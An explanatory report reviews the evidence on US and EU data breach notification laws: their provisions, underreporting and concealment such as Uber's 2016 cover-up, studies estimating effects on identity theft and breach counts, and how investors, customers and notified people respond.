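# Do data breach notification laws work? The evidence, and what it implies for AI disclosure laws

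## What do breach notification laws require, and how many breaches go unreported?

A breach notification law requires an organisation that loses personal data, or has it stolen, to tell the people affected and, in some places, a regulator. The law does not set a standard for how well the data must be protected. Legislators have since applied the same idea to artificial intelligence, through disclosure laws that require developers to publish safety practices, report incidents, or both. Breach notification laws have existed for more than twenty years, so their record gives some idea of how much a duty to disclose changes what firms do.

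California was the first state to adopt a breach notification law. The governor signed *SB 1386* on 25 September 2002, and the duty to notify began on 1 July 2003. Its passage owed a good deal to luck. Joe Simitian, a legislator who helped to introduce it, listed among the causes a spelling error, a page-three news story and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator". Eight more states adopted a law in 2005 and nineteen in 2006, and forty-five had one by the end of 2009, according to Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, which also quotes Simitian. South Dakota and Alabama were the last of the fifty states to adopt one, in 2018, according to Inside Privacy's *State Data Breach Notification Laws 2018 in Review*.

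### What the laws require

The state laws require a firm to give timely notice when an unauthorised person has probably acquired personal information, which usually means a name together with something like a driver's licence or credit card number. At least twenty-five of the laws that Romanosky and colleagues compared required notice whenever a firm could reasonably assume that an unauthorised person had the data. Others contained a risk-of-harm threshold, which lets a firm skip notification when it judges that a breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. Under these laws, the firm that would pay for the notice decides, at least at first, whether notice is required.

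Firms usually don't have to give notice of a breach if the data was encrypted. The exemption typically requires that the decryption key also stayed safe, according to the *US State Breach Notification Chart* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy officers. Digital Watch's *IAPP updates US state breach notification resource as legal differences persist* reports that such exemptions appear across the state laws.

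*Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), by the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, surveys the statutes in the fifty states and the District of Columbia and is the fullest source on most other provisions. Only nine of these 51 jurisdictions cover paper records. Twenty set a deadline of 30 to 60 days, and the rest use wording such as "without unreasonable delay". California adopted a 30-day limit in 2025. Among the California notices from 2020 to 2025 for which the group had the dates needed to measure the delay, only about 10% would have met that limit.

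Thirty-six jurisdictions require organizations to report breaches to the attorney general or another state agency, but only 21 post the reports online. Small breaches are often exempt. North Dakota and Oregon require a report only when a breach affects at least 250 of their residents, according to Digital Watch, and many other states set the threshold at 1,000, though Connecticut and New York require a report for a breach of any size. A larger gap is that 42 jurisdictions exempt financial institutions that comply with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Those institutions report to federal banking regulators, who do not publish the reports.

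Penalties also vary widely. Romanosky and colleagues found that they were capped at $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida, while many states specified no maximum. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 24 jurisdictions where affected people also have a private right of action, which lets them sue a firm that broke the law.

The European Union has had a general breach notification rule since 2018, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains how an organisation's duties increase with the risk. An organisation that loses a well-encrypted laptop does not have to tell anyone if it still has both the key and a copy of the data. If a breach does pose a risk, the organisation must tell the national data protection authority, where feasible within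 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The 72-hour limit looks strict compared with the American deadlines, which firms on average use in full. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep an internal record of every breach, so that the authority can check later whether they were right not to report it. An organisation that doesn't keep this record can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

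### Two routes from a notice to less identity theft

Legislators expected the laws to work through both the people who receive notices and the firms that must send them. Someone who learns that a shop has lost their card number can cancel the card, close unused accounts or place a fraud alert on their credit file, which requires lenders to take extra steps to verify identity. A credit freeze is a stronger measure that stops lenders from seeing the file, so a thief cannot open a new account that needs a credit check, but it does not protect existing accounts.

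A firm that announces a breach has to send letters, staff telephone lines, replace cards and buy credit monitoring for customers. It also faces bad publicity. Foreseeing this gives firms a reason to spend on security beforehand, even if they have never had a breach. Supporters of the laws often quote Justice Louis Brandeis's phrase that sunlight is a disinfectant.

Notification laws had critics from the start. Fred Cate, quoted by Romanosky and colleagues, argued that a letter is inadequate if breaches harm people, because it shifts the burden onto the victim, and a waste of money if they don't. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues add that victims cannot remedy some leaks. For example, a patient cannot change a leaked medical record as they would a password.

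Neither route affects identity thefts that begin with a stolen wallet or papers taken from a bin. It is unclear how many thefts begin with data that firms hold. In a telephone survey for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 12% of identity thefts came from dealings with firms, but 56% of victims did not know the cause. Researchers at Utica College examined 517 Secret Service cases, about half of which had a known source, and traced 26.5% of that half to firms.

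### Breaches that never reach the record

Everything above depends on an organisation sending a notice. Organisations often do not send one because they have not detected the breach, have judged it exempt, or have hidden it.

Undetected breaches are the hardest to measure, and no good count of them exists. The UK science and technology department's (DSIT's) *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers only incidents that organisations noticed and were willing to mention, so DSIT warns that its totals may be too low. In the survey, 69% of large businesses and 42% of micro businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year. Large businesses are more attractive targets, but they probably also look harder for breaches. Only 30% of all businesses monitored what users did on their systems. Victims seldom expose breaches that organisations miss, because many cannot say where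 the thief got their details.

The same survey is more helpful on incidents that organisations notice and decide not to report. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 40% reported their most disruptive one to anybody outside. Of those that did not, 72% thought it too insignificant, and 10% did not know whom to tell. The businesses that did not report had not necessarily broken the law, since about half of the affected businesses had met nothing worse than phishing, the median cost was £0, and many of these incidents will have exposed no personal data. But the way firms decide whether to report should worry a regulator. Interviewers often found informal ideas of what counts as reportable, and one charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice had not known that it had to report anything. Among the 204 businesses that did report to someone beyond their IT provider or parent company,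 26% told a bank or card company and 2% told the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law.

Under American rules, public filings can account for only a small fraction of the people affected by a breach. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found fifteen public filings about the breach, from four states, confirming a total of about 18,400 people affected. The attackers claimed 275 million. Nobody has verified their number, which is far higher than the 30 million or so users that Canvas's owner, Instructure, gives for the platform, but 18,400 must be too low. This may partly be because many state laws do not count usernames, email addresses and messages as personal information, and Instructure said that the attackers took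 these but no passwords or government identifiers.

Researchers can study concealed breaches only if they later come to light. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) combined two databases of incidents to identify 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015, about three quarters of which exposed confidential information. They classed an attack as disclosed if the firm announced it before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time (143 cases). They classed it as withheld if the firm had known about it for at least two days and kept quiet, and an outsider then exposed it (47 cases). In the remaining 86 cases, the firm called the attack immaterial or, in 30 of them, did not respond to the reports. A firm that is silent after two days may still be fixing the vulnerability rather than concealing the attack, but the results were similar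 with cut-offs of 14, 21 and 30 days.

The withheld attacks scored 4.9 on a ten-point severity index, against 4.3 for disclosed attacks, though the difference was only borderline significant. Share prices also fell further when withheld attacks became public than they did after disclosed attacks. Firms that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker internal controls, which fits the idea that managers disclose attacks when they expect them to be discovered anyway.

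Amir and colleagues also estimated how strong the suspicion has to be before a manager talks. A manager who stays silent still pays a small price, because investors discount the shares of any firm that might be hiding something. Silence pays as long as announcing the attack would cost more than this discount. At the tipping point the two are equal:

loss from announcing = probability that investors assign to a hidden attack × average loss from a hidden attack

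Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a firm announced an attack, and by 3.56% after outsiders exposed one that the firm had withheld. If the losses that firms announce are spread evenly between zero and the tipping point, the tipping point is twice their average, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 0.40, so managers disclosed attacks only once investors already saw about a 40% chance of one. This figure is rough, because the 0.72% fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is also not the share of attacks that firms conceal, which remains unknown because attacks that stay secret never enter the data. The study concerns news withheld from investors, and separate rules govern disclosure to them. A firm could break those rules and still obey a breach notification law, or the reverse.

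Uber is the best-known example of a company that hid a breach from everyone. In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at the company, and Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, had testified to it under oath only days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting software flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. New management disclosed the breach a year later, and in 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions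 in March 2025. Neither charge came from a breach notification law, and prosecutors could bring the obstruction charge only because the FTC happened to be investigating Uber already.

Notices have also become less informative. In the first half of 2025, 69% omitted the attack vector (how the intruder got in), according to the *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit. A year later the share was 76%, the worst the centre has recorded, according to its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which pools all the public filings on each breach, reports a lower figure but the same trend. It could not determine the cause of 34% of breaches in the first half of 2026, up from 22.6% in 2022. It attributes this mainly to state agencies that publish a summary table without the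 notification letter. But even among breaches with a public letter, the share with no identifiable cause has more than doubled.

### Why recorded breaches can rise while real ones fall

Underreporting limits what the laws can achieve, and it also spoils the most obvious test of them. A new law makes firms report breaches that they would once have kept to themselves. Take an invented state in which the law works well on both counts, so that firms suffer fewer breaches and report more of them:

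| | Real breaches | Share reported | Recorded breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| After the law | 80 | 60% | 48 |

Real breaches fall by a fifth, but officially recorded breaches rise by 60%, so anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that the law had backfired.

Difference-in-differences is a standard method for separating the effect of a law from whatever else changed in the same years. It compares the change in places that adopted the law with the change over the same period in places that had not. Suppose that identity theft reports, the complaints that victims make to the FTC, rise from 100 to 110 per 100,000 residents in a state that adopts a law, and from 90 to 108 in a state without one. The reports rise by 10 in the first state and 18 in the second, so the estimated effect of the law is 8 fewer reports per 100,000. The states can start at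 different levels, but the estimate relies on the assumption that reports would have risen by the same amount in both states without the law.

Difference-in-differences does not make breach counts a reliable measure of a law's effect. Suppose the invented state has a neighbour with no law, where 100 breaches occur in each period and 30% are reported. The neighbour's count stays at 30 while the adopting state's rises from 30 to 48, so the method shows 18 extra breaches in the adopting state, which actually had 20 fewer. Romanosky and colleagues therefore measured identity theft reports instead. Those reports do not depend on what firms disclose, although a notice may itself prompt a victim to complain to the FTC, which would mask some of the law's benefit.

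States passed similar laws in different years, so until the last states adopted them in 2018, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't. This comparison would be misleading if states had passed their laws because identity theft was surging. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this and found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws earlier or faster.

The laws are also hard to evaluate because each one covers a state's residents wherever the company is based. An Oregon retailer that loses data on Californians must notify them under California's law, regardless of Oregon's. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Security Breach Notification Law Goes into Effect July 1, 2003* (2003) told companies this a week before the first law took effect. A national chain based in a state without a law therefore had a reason to improve its security from 2003,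 which would also protect its customers in states that had not yet legislated. Difference-in-differences studies treat those states as unaffected and subtract their gain from the estimate, so they will tend to understate what the laws achieve through firms' investment. The effect on notified people is easier to isolate if firms notify only residents of states that require it. The comparison is also cleaner for schools, hospitals and state agencies, whose breaches usually affect residents of a single state.

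## Do the laws reduce identity theft and data breaches?

The best-known estimate, published by Romanosky and colleagues in 2011, is that breach notification laws cut identity theft by 6.1%. It is based on identity theft reports to the FTC from all 50 states for 2002 to 2009. Later studies used data covering more years and different methods, and some concluded that the laws do nothing, although their estimates for identity theft are closer to the original than that conclusion suggests. The evidence on whether the laws reduce the number of breaches is weaker and more contradictory.

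### The original estimate

The FTC published only annual totals, so Romanosky and colleagues obtained monthly figures through a freedom of information request and grouped them into half-years. Sixteen half-years in 50 states gave them 800 observations. They then ran a difference-in-differences regression, which in simplified form is:

log(identity theft reports) = state effect + half-year effect + β × law + controls + error

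The state effect controls for whatever stays constant about a state, and the half-year effect controls for whatever changes in all states at once, such as a scare in the national news. "Law" equals 1 when a state has a breach notification law in force and 0 otherwise. Because the outcome is a logarithm, β is roughly the proportional change in reports associated with having a law. The controls included income, unemployment, population, credit freeze laws, and reports of other consumer fraud, which served as a proxy for causes of identity theft unrelated to breaches.

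In the paper's manuscript, β is −0.057, a fall of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The result is more fragile than this interval suggests. When the researchers used reports per 100,000 residents instead of the logarithm, the fall was about 4% and significant only at the 10% level, and without the controls it was not significant even at that level. Reports were about 3% lower a year after adoption, but there was no significant change at six or eighteen months.

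Romanosky and colleagues found no significant effect in a 2008 draft that used data up to 2006. The draft had less data from after the laws took effect, because most states with a law by then had adopted it only in 2006 and so provided at most a year's worth.

The published abstract describes the 6.1% as a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches". This is misleading, because the FTC reports cover identity theft of every kind, including thefts that began with a stolen wallet. If the laws affect only thefts that begin with data held by firms, the fall in those thefts must be larger. A survey by Javelin Research, which the paper cites, put their share at 35%. Take 100 identity theft reports, 35 of them from firm-held data, and suppose that a law prevents 5.7 of the 35:

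5.7 ÷ 35 = 0.16, or a fall of about 16%

This simple division depends heavily on the 35% figure, which nobody knows with confidence. Corrupt employees account for 15 of Javelin's 35 percentage points, and data stolen from a company that handled the victim's finances accounts for only 6. If the true share were 12%, as in the FTC's telephone survey, the laws would have had to prevent nearly half of all identity thefts that used data held by firms. That is hard to believe of laws that mostly require firms to send letters, so either the share is higher or the estimated effect is too large.

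Romanosky and colleagues also put a value on the fall. They multiplied it by the average amount stolen per victim in 2005 and the average number of reports a year:

0.057 × $6,383 × 238,791 = $86.9 million a year

Victims would get little of this saving, because banks and merchants absorb most of the loss. The average victim lost $422, so victims would save about $6 million. But very few victims report to the FTC. Javelin's figures imply 8.9 million victims in 2005, while the FTC received about 248,000 reports. If unreported thefts fell by the same percentage, the total saving would be around $3 billion.

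### Whether the effect lasted

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, extended the FTC data to 2019, using 765 annual observations from the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They found a statistically significant fall of about 5% for 2005 to 2010, close to the original estimate. For the whole period, the fall was about 3% and no longer significant. They concluded that the laws had done little in the longer term.

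Their numbers do not establish that. The standard error for the whole period implies a 95% range from an 8% fall to a 2% rise, so a 6% fall remains quite possible. Their separate estimates for each year after adoption put reports about 3% lower in the first year, 7% lower in the fourth and 9% lower in the tenth. None of these falls is statistically significant, but they do not shrink over time. The margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points either side to about 26, as one would expect when hardly any states without a law remain for comparison.

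Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) used the synthetic control method on reports from 2000 to 2020. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of non-adopting states, built to match an adopting state's reports before its law. Suppose the adopting state had 60, 70 and 80 reports per 100,000 residents in the three years before its law. An equal mix of a state with 50, 60 and 70 and a state with 70, 80 and 90 matches it exactly. If the mix then rises to 95 while the adopting state rises only to 90, the estimated effect is 5 fewer reports per 100,000. States adopted their laws in different years, so Kesari built a control for each adopting state and averaged the differences.

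On average, a state's first breach notification law was associated with 4.5 (5.6%) fewer reports per 100,000, though reports rose in some states. The method does not produce conventional confidence intervals, so Kesari assigned imaginary laws to states at random 500 times and found that the real estimate was near the edge of the range of estimates this produced. Elsewhere in the article, Kesari writes that there is little evidence that the basic duty to notify affected identity theft, which seems inconsistent with this result.

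| Study | Period | Change in identity theft reports | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues, manuscript | 2002–2009 | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2010 | −5.1% | −8.9% to −1.1% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | −3.1% | −8.2% to +2.4% |
| Kesari, first law in each state | 2000–2020 | −5.6% | not calculated |

All four estimates lie between 3% and 6%. They all use FTC reports and largely the same states, so they are not independent, and a flaw in the reports would affect all of them. But they give no good reason to think the true effect is zero or large.

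The studies also differ on when some states adopted a law. Romanosky and colleagues date the laws of Florida and Texas to 2005, Connecticut's to 2006 and Vermont's to 2007. Vaaler and Greenwood give 2014 for Florida, 2009 for Texas and 2012 for Connecticut and Vermont. The later dates match amendments in Kesari's list of provisions, such as a new duty to tell the state regulator. If Vaaler and Greenwood mistakenly used amendment dates, they counted some years with a law as years without one, which would tend to pull their estimates towards zero. Kesari also describes Texas and Florida as late adopters, so that study may have the same problem.

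### Whether firms have fewer breaches

Vaaler and Greenwood mainly studied breaches themselves, using the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database to count the breaches and exposed records in each state and year. Neither number fell significantly after states adopted a law. The result was the same for outside hacks, employees' errors, companies outside the S&P 500, and laws with a private right of action. Vaaler and Greenwood call these "precisely estimated nulls", meaning the estimates are close to zero, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out any effect that matters.

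The margins are not narrow. For the number of breaches, the coefficient is −0.039 and its standard error 0.117. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.269 to 0.190, and because these are changes in a logarithm, they have to be converted:

e^−0.269 = 0.76 and e^0.190 = 1.21

The data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in breaches to a 21% rise. The results therefore don't rule out either no effect or a reduction of a fifth, which would be a great success. The estimate for exposed records is even less precise, ranging from a 71% fall to more than a fourfold rise.

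Vaaler and Greenwood defend the term with an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than the smallest one worth caring about. They set that threshold at 36% of a standard deviation. The number of exposed records varies so much between states and years that this comes to 1.74 on the logarithmic scale, so an 82% fall would count as negligible. For the number of breaches, the threshold is 6.75 a year, which they appear to compare directly with the coefficient of −0.039, even though the two are in different units. On the coefficient's scale, 6.75 would mean that breaches had multiplied by about 850, so almost any result would pass.

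Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because extra reporting can hide a fall in actual breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a working paper by Nieuwesteeg (2017), who found that the laws raised the number of notifications in the same database. Fourteen states also began publishing breach reports between 2005 and 2019, which made their breaches easier to collect. To check for this, Vaaler and Greenwood left out breaches sourced from state attorneys general and looked separately at healthcare breaches, many of which come from a federal source, and still found no significant change. The database may also assign every record in a breach to the firm's home state instead of the states where the affected people live.

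Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, followed individual firms instead of state totals and reached the opposite conclusion. They also used difference-in-differences and the states' different adoption dates, and found that firms had significantly fewer breaches once the laws applied to them. Both outside attacks and breaches that began inside the firm fell. The drop was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, operated under stricter privacy protection, or held more intangible and digital assets. Such firms have more to lose from a breach, so this pattern fits the idea that the laws work by making firms more careful. The researchers also found changes in how firms managed their IT, which fits the same idea.

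Better reporting cannot easily explain this result, because it would increase the number of recorded breaches. Concealment could explain it, because once a notice becomes expensive, some firms may hide breaches they would previously have disclosed. Recorded breaches could then fall even if actual breaches did not. It is also hard to tell when the laws first applied to a firm with customers in many states. On balance, the firm-level result is some evidence that the laws prevent breaches, and the state-level result is too imprecise to weaken that evidence much.

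### Which provisions matter

If the laws work by putting pressure on firms, stricter laws should work better. Romanosky and colleagues tested this by singling out laws that required notice whenever someone had probably acquired the data, covered government and data brokers as well as businesses, and allowed private lawsuits. These laws had no significant extra effect. Kesari examined the provisions one at a time and found considerable differences:

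| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Change per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice required if encrypted data is stolen with its key | −11.5% | −15.7 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% | −10.7 |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% | −7.9 |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% | −10.4 |
| Any breach notification law | −5.6% | −4.5 |
| Private right of action | −3.4% | −3.7 |
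| No risk-of-harm threshold | +4.9% | +5.2 |

The finding about regulators is the most interesting for policy, because it suggests that notices work better when they also reach someone with the power to investigate. But it is sensitive to a few states. When Kesari removed states whose synthetic control matched their past poorly, the fall shrank from about 10% to 6%, close to the figure for having any notification law. Arizona had by far the largest fall, at more than 100 reports per 100,000. Its rule took effect only in August 2018, which left barely two years of later data, although Kesari says the analysis left out states that adopted the rule after 2017.

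States also tend to pass these provisions together. According to the dates in Kesari's appendix, 19 states have a fixed deadline, and ten of them introduced it on the same day as notice to the regulator. Florida added a deadline, notice to the regulator and notice to credit reporting agencies on 1 July 2014. A synthetic control can show that reports fell in Florida afterwards, but not which of the three provisions was responsible. For the same reason, adding up the percentages in the table would not reliably predict the effect of a law with every provision.

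The evidence is even weaker for the increase where firms have to disclose low-risk breaches. Kesari lists only eight places whose laws lack a risk-of-harm threshold, and leaves California out of the estimate because earlier data is missing. Vaaler and Greenwood classified the same statutes and show about twenty such places. With so much disagreement about which laws belong in the group, an average increase of 5% for the group does not mean much.

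Sullivan and Maniff (2016), whose results Kesari summarises, made an earlier comparison of provisions using a regression on data up to 2015. Like Kesari, they found less identity theft where laws required notice to regulators and credit reporting agencies, and where laws included a private right of action. But they found more identity theft where laws had deadlines, encryption rules or a risk-of-harm threshold, while Kesari found the reverse for all three. Kesari attributes the differences to the longer period and the choice of method. If results change direction for those reasons, they are a poor basis for choosing between provisions. Only the finding on notice to regulators and credit reporting agencies has much support, since it appears in both studies and is of a reasonable size.

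### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A law can reduce identity theft without preventing breaches if people who receive a notice cancel their cards in time. This could explain why Vaaler and Greenwood's early results showed less identity theft but no clear change in breaches.

The measured effect also depends on the period studied. Kesari suggests that late adopters might have gained less because national firms had already adjusted to the first laws. Vaaler and Greenwood point out that identity theft also changed in the 2010s, with online markets for stolen identities and more personal data exposed on social media. If thefts from other sources grow, a law that prevents the same number of thefts as before will reduce the total by a smaller percentage.

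The most awkward problem is that notices may prompt more victims to complain to the FTC. If a law prevented 10% of identity thefts but made the remaining victims 5% more likely to report, reports would fall by only 5.5% (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945). Researchers would then miss almost half of the law's benefit.

Romanosky and colleagues tried to account for this by counting how often two newspapers in each state used the phrase "identity theft". Their result held, but newspaper coverage is a poor measure of how people react to a letter about their own data. Kesari considers whether such letters also explain the rise in reports where firms must disclose low-risk breaches. He doubts it, because reports fell after states adopted their first laws. But reports could fall under an ordinary law even if letters prompt more people to report, because the law could prevent more thefts than it adds reports.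 A law that also covers low-risk breaches sends many more letters and prevents few additional thefts. The 5% rise could therefore reflect more complaints rather than more theft, and legislators should not take it as evidence that fuller disclosure causes identity theft.

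## Do investors, customers, notified people and firms respond as the laws assume?

Counts of identity thefts and breaches cannot show how a law achieves its effect, so researchers have also tested whether investors and customers punish firms that lose data, whether notified people protect themselves, and whether firms spend more on security. Investors and customers seem to react less than supporters of the laws assume, although some studies that found no reaction could easily have missed one.

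### Investors

An event study measures how far a share price moves around an announcement, after subtracting the movement expected from the market. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers use the share's earlier returns to estimate α, its usual daily return when the market is flat, and β, how strongly it follows the market. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market falls by 1% on the day a firm announces a breach. The share would normally have fallen by 1.2%, so if it falls by 2%, the abnormal return is −0.8%. Share prices move for many reasons, so researchers average the abnormal returns over many announcements.

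Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, did this for 79 breaches at listed companies between 2000 and early 2006. They left out breaches that coincided with other major news about the company, such as a merger.

| Period | Average abnormal return | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the announcement | −0.41% | Yes |
| To the end of the next day | −0.58% | Yes |
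| To the second day after | −0.46% | No |
| To the fifth day after | +0.21% | No |
| To the tenth day after | +1.3% | No |

Even the fall on the first day was typically small, and its statistical significance depends on the method used. The median fall was only 0.22%, and 42% of the companies had no abnormal fall. When the researchers predicted each share's return from its own past average instead of the market, the fall was 0.35% and no longer significant. Larger breaches do seem to lead to larger falls. Shares fell by an average of 2.66% on the day after the nine breaches that exposed more than 500,000 people were announced, but rose slightly for breaches of fewer than 100,000 people. Shares in the data broker ChoicePoint fell from $46.01 to $37.64 in the weeks after it admitted giving criminals access to 163,000 credit reports, but they had recovered a year later.

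Later studies have larger samples and find similar falls. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed firms from 2012 to 2022. Share prices fell by 0.15% on the day and 0.30% over three days. Over eleven days the estimated fall was larger, at 0.39%, but less precise and not statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that prices recovered.

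Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali put the average loss on the day at $309 million by multiplying the average fall by the firms' average market value of $206 billion. This is probably too high. Acquisti and colleagues got a loss of more than $140 million with the same calculation, but only about $10 million when they applied each company's abnormal return to its own market value, because some of the largest companies had lost very little.

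A meta-analysis of 63 event studies, covering 20,936 announcements, found a significant overall fall in share prices, which varied in size with the type of breach, the date, the country and the size of the firm. But Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, give a reason to doubt the significance of many such results. The usual tests assume that firms' abnormal returns are unrelated to each other and that an attack does not make a share more volatile. Celeny and colleagues found an average fall of 0.7% to 0.9% over three days for 167 incidents, which was significant or nearly so on the usual tests but not when they corrected for both assumptions. Data breaches alone showed a weakly significant fall of about 1.3%. If the studies in the meta-analysis share this flaw, pooling them does not remove it.

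Investors therefore probably do lower the share price of firms that lose personal data, but typically by 1% or less. Whether that is enough to change a firm's behaviour depends on how likely a breach is. For example, a 0.4% fall would cost the shareholders of a hypothetical $10 billion company $40 million. If the company had a 5% chance of a breach each year and better security halved it, shareholders would save an expected $1 million a year (0.025 × $40 million). Avoiding the fall would then justify spending up to $1 million a year on that security, but almost nothing if the share price recovered within a week.

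Event studies measure how a firm's share price changes when a breach becomes public, whether or not a law forced the firm to announce it, so they do not measure the effect of a law. They also cover only firms with publicly traded shares. Acquisti and colleagues compiled a wider list of about 200 privacy incidents, and nearly a third were at educational institutions and government bodies.

### Customers

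Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, argue that the laws discipline firms mainly through the fear of losing sales. They studied a 2014 breach at Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, in which criminals used malware on the tills to steal 56 million card numbers. The journalist Brian Krebs broke the news on 2 September. They found no loss of sales after the breach and concluded that the laws may be ineffective.

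The bad publicity affected every Home Depot store, so the researchers compared stores near a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, with stores farther from one. Of the 302 stores in their data, 188 had a Lowe's within three miles. Angry customers of those stores could easily switch, so if customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales there should have fallen further than at the other 114. Over 20 weeks around the news, the estimated difference was zero to two decimal places. Varying the radius between one and six miles barely changed this result.

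This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sales estimate is imprecise. The standard error on the logarithm of sales is 0.09, which gives a 95% range of roughly −0.18 to 0.18, or from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. The test could not have detected a 5% loss of sales, even though a loss of that size would alarm a retailer. The estimate for the number of customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely.

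The data also cover only debit card payments that went through one bank. Home Depot customers who switched to cash would look like lost sales, and customers of other banks are missing. A bigger problem is that the method detects only differences between the two groups of stores. If customers everywhere spent less, or switched to independent hardware shops, sales could fall equally in both groups and the estimate would still be zero.

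Rahul Telang, one of the researchers, also co-authored the 2006 study of share prices and the 2011 study that found less identity theft, so the three findings do not come from independent teams. They are compatible, since people can protect themselves and remain customers of the firm.

Other studies have found that some customers do react. Janakiraman and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Hydari and colleagues, studied a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which was breached. Affected customers spent less in that channel but moved to the retailer's unaffected channel, and the drop in spending faded with time. Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, cites two studies with conflicting results. Kwon and Johnson found that breaches reduced hospitals' outpatient visits and admissions over three years, while Ko and Dorantes found that sales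 grew more at breached firms than at comparable firms over the following four quarters.

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a nationally representative American survey by the research organisation RAND, found that only 11% of respondents said they had stopped dealing with a company after a breach. Staying may be sensible. Hydari and colleagues point out that one breach barely changes a customer's estimate of the chance of another at the same firm. To gain by leaving, the customer would also need to know that a competitor was safer, and a breach notice gives no information about competitors.

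### Notified people

The best evidence of what people do after a breach comes from their credit files. In 2012 a hacker used employees' login details to take 3.8 million Social Security numbers from the South Carolina Department of Revenue. The breach affected about 81% of the state's residents, and the state offered them a year of free credit monitoring. *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2017) compared these residents with similar people in other states.

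After the breach, 29% of South Carolina residents signed up for credit watches, a form of monitoring. Residents were also 34 times as likely as the comparison group to freeze their credit files, and five times as likely to place an initial fraud alert. Very few people had such protection before, so even these large multiples represent a small share of residents. If 1 person in 5,000 would normally have had a freeze, a 34-fold increase would bring the share to only 0.7%. Most of the response was therefore monitoring, which can reveal a fraudulent account early but does not stop a thief from opening one.

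The South Carolina response is also poor evidence of what a letter achieves. The state announced the breach on 26 October, and the free monitoring had about 693,000 sign-ups by 7 November, but the letters did not go out until 10 December. Publicity and the free offer must have prompted those early sign-ups. Publicity alone was not enough, because people in neighbouring states who saw the same television news, but whose data was safe, did almost nothing.

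Victims kept their credit cards, had similar balances and stayed with their lenders. This doesn't show that customers forgive firms for losing their data, because the lenders weren't responsible for the breach and taxpayers can't switch to another revenue department.

Surveys suggest that people do more, but they rely on self-reports. In the RAND survey, 62% of respondents reported accepting free monitoring, about twice the share in South Carolina. People who acted on a notice are probably more likely to remember it, which would inflate the survey figure. Survey figures for password changes vary widely. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (Abramova and Böhme, 2023) cites one survey in which half of respondents had changed a password or PIN after a notice, and another in which 88% of breach victims had changed their passwords.

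The notices themselves may explain some of the inaction. In the RAND survey, 44% of people who had received a notice already knew about the breach. Bisogni analysed 445 notices from 2014 and recommended stricter rules on their content, so that firms could not play down the risk. He also wanted every notice to say when the breach happened and when the firm detected it, from which readers could work out how long a thief might have had their data. Only fifteen states then specified what a notice had to contain.

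A low response to breach notices isn't enough to show notification fatigue, which is a decline in people's attention and response as they receive more notices. Critics of the laws often blame inaction on fatigue, but Abramova and Böhme attribute it partly to the effort that protection takes and partly to people's lack of concern about particular accounts or data, and both would apply just as much to a first notice. Even a declining response wouldn't prove fatigue, because someone who froze their credit file after one breach doesn't need to do so again after the next.

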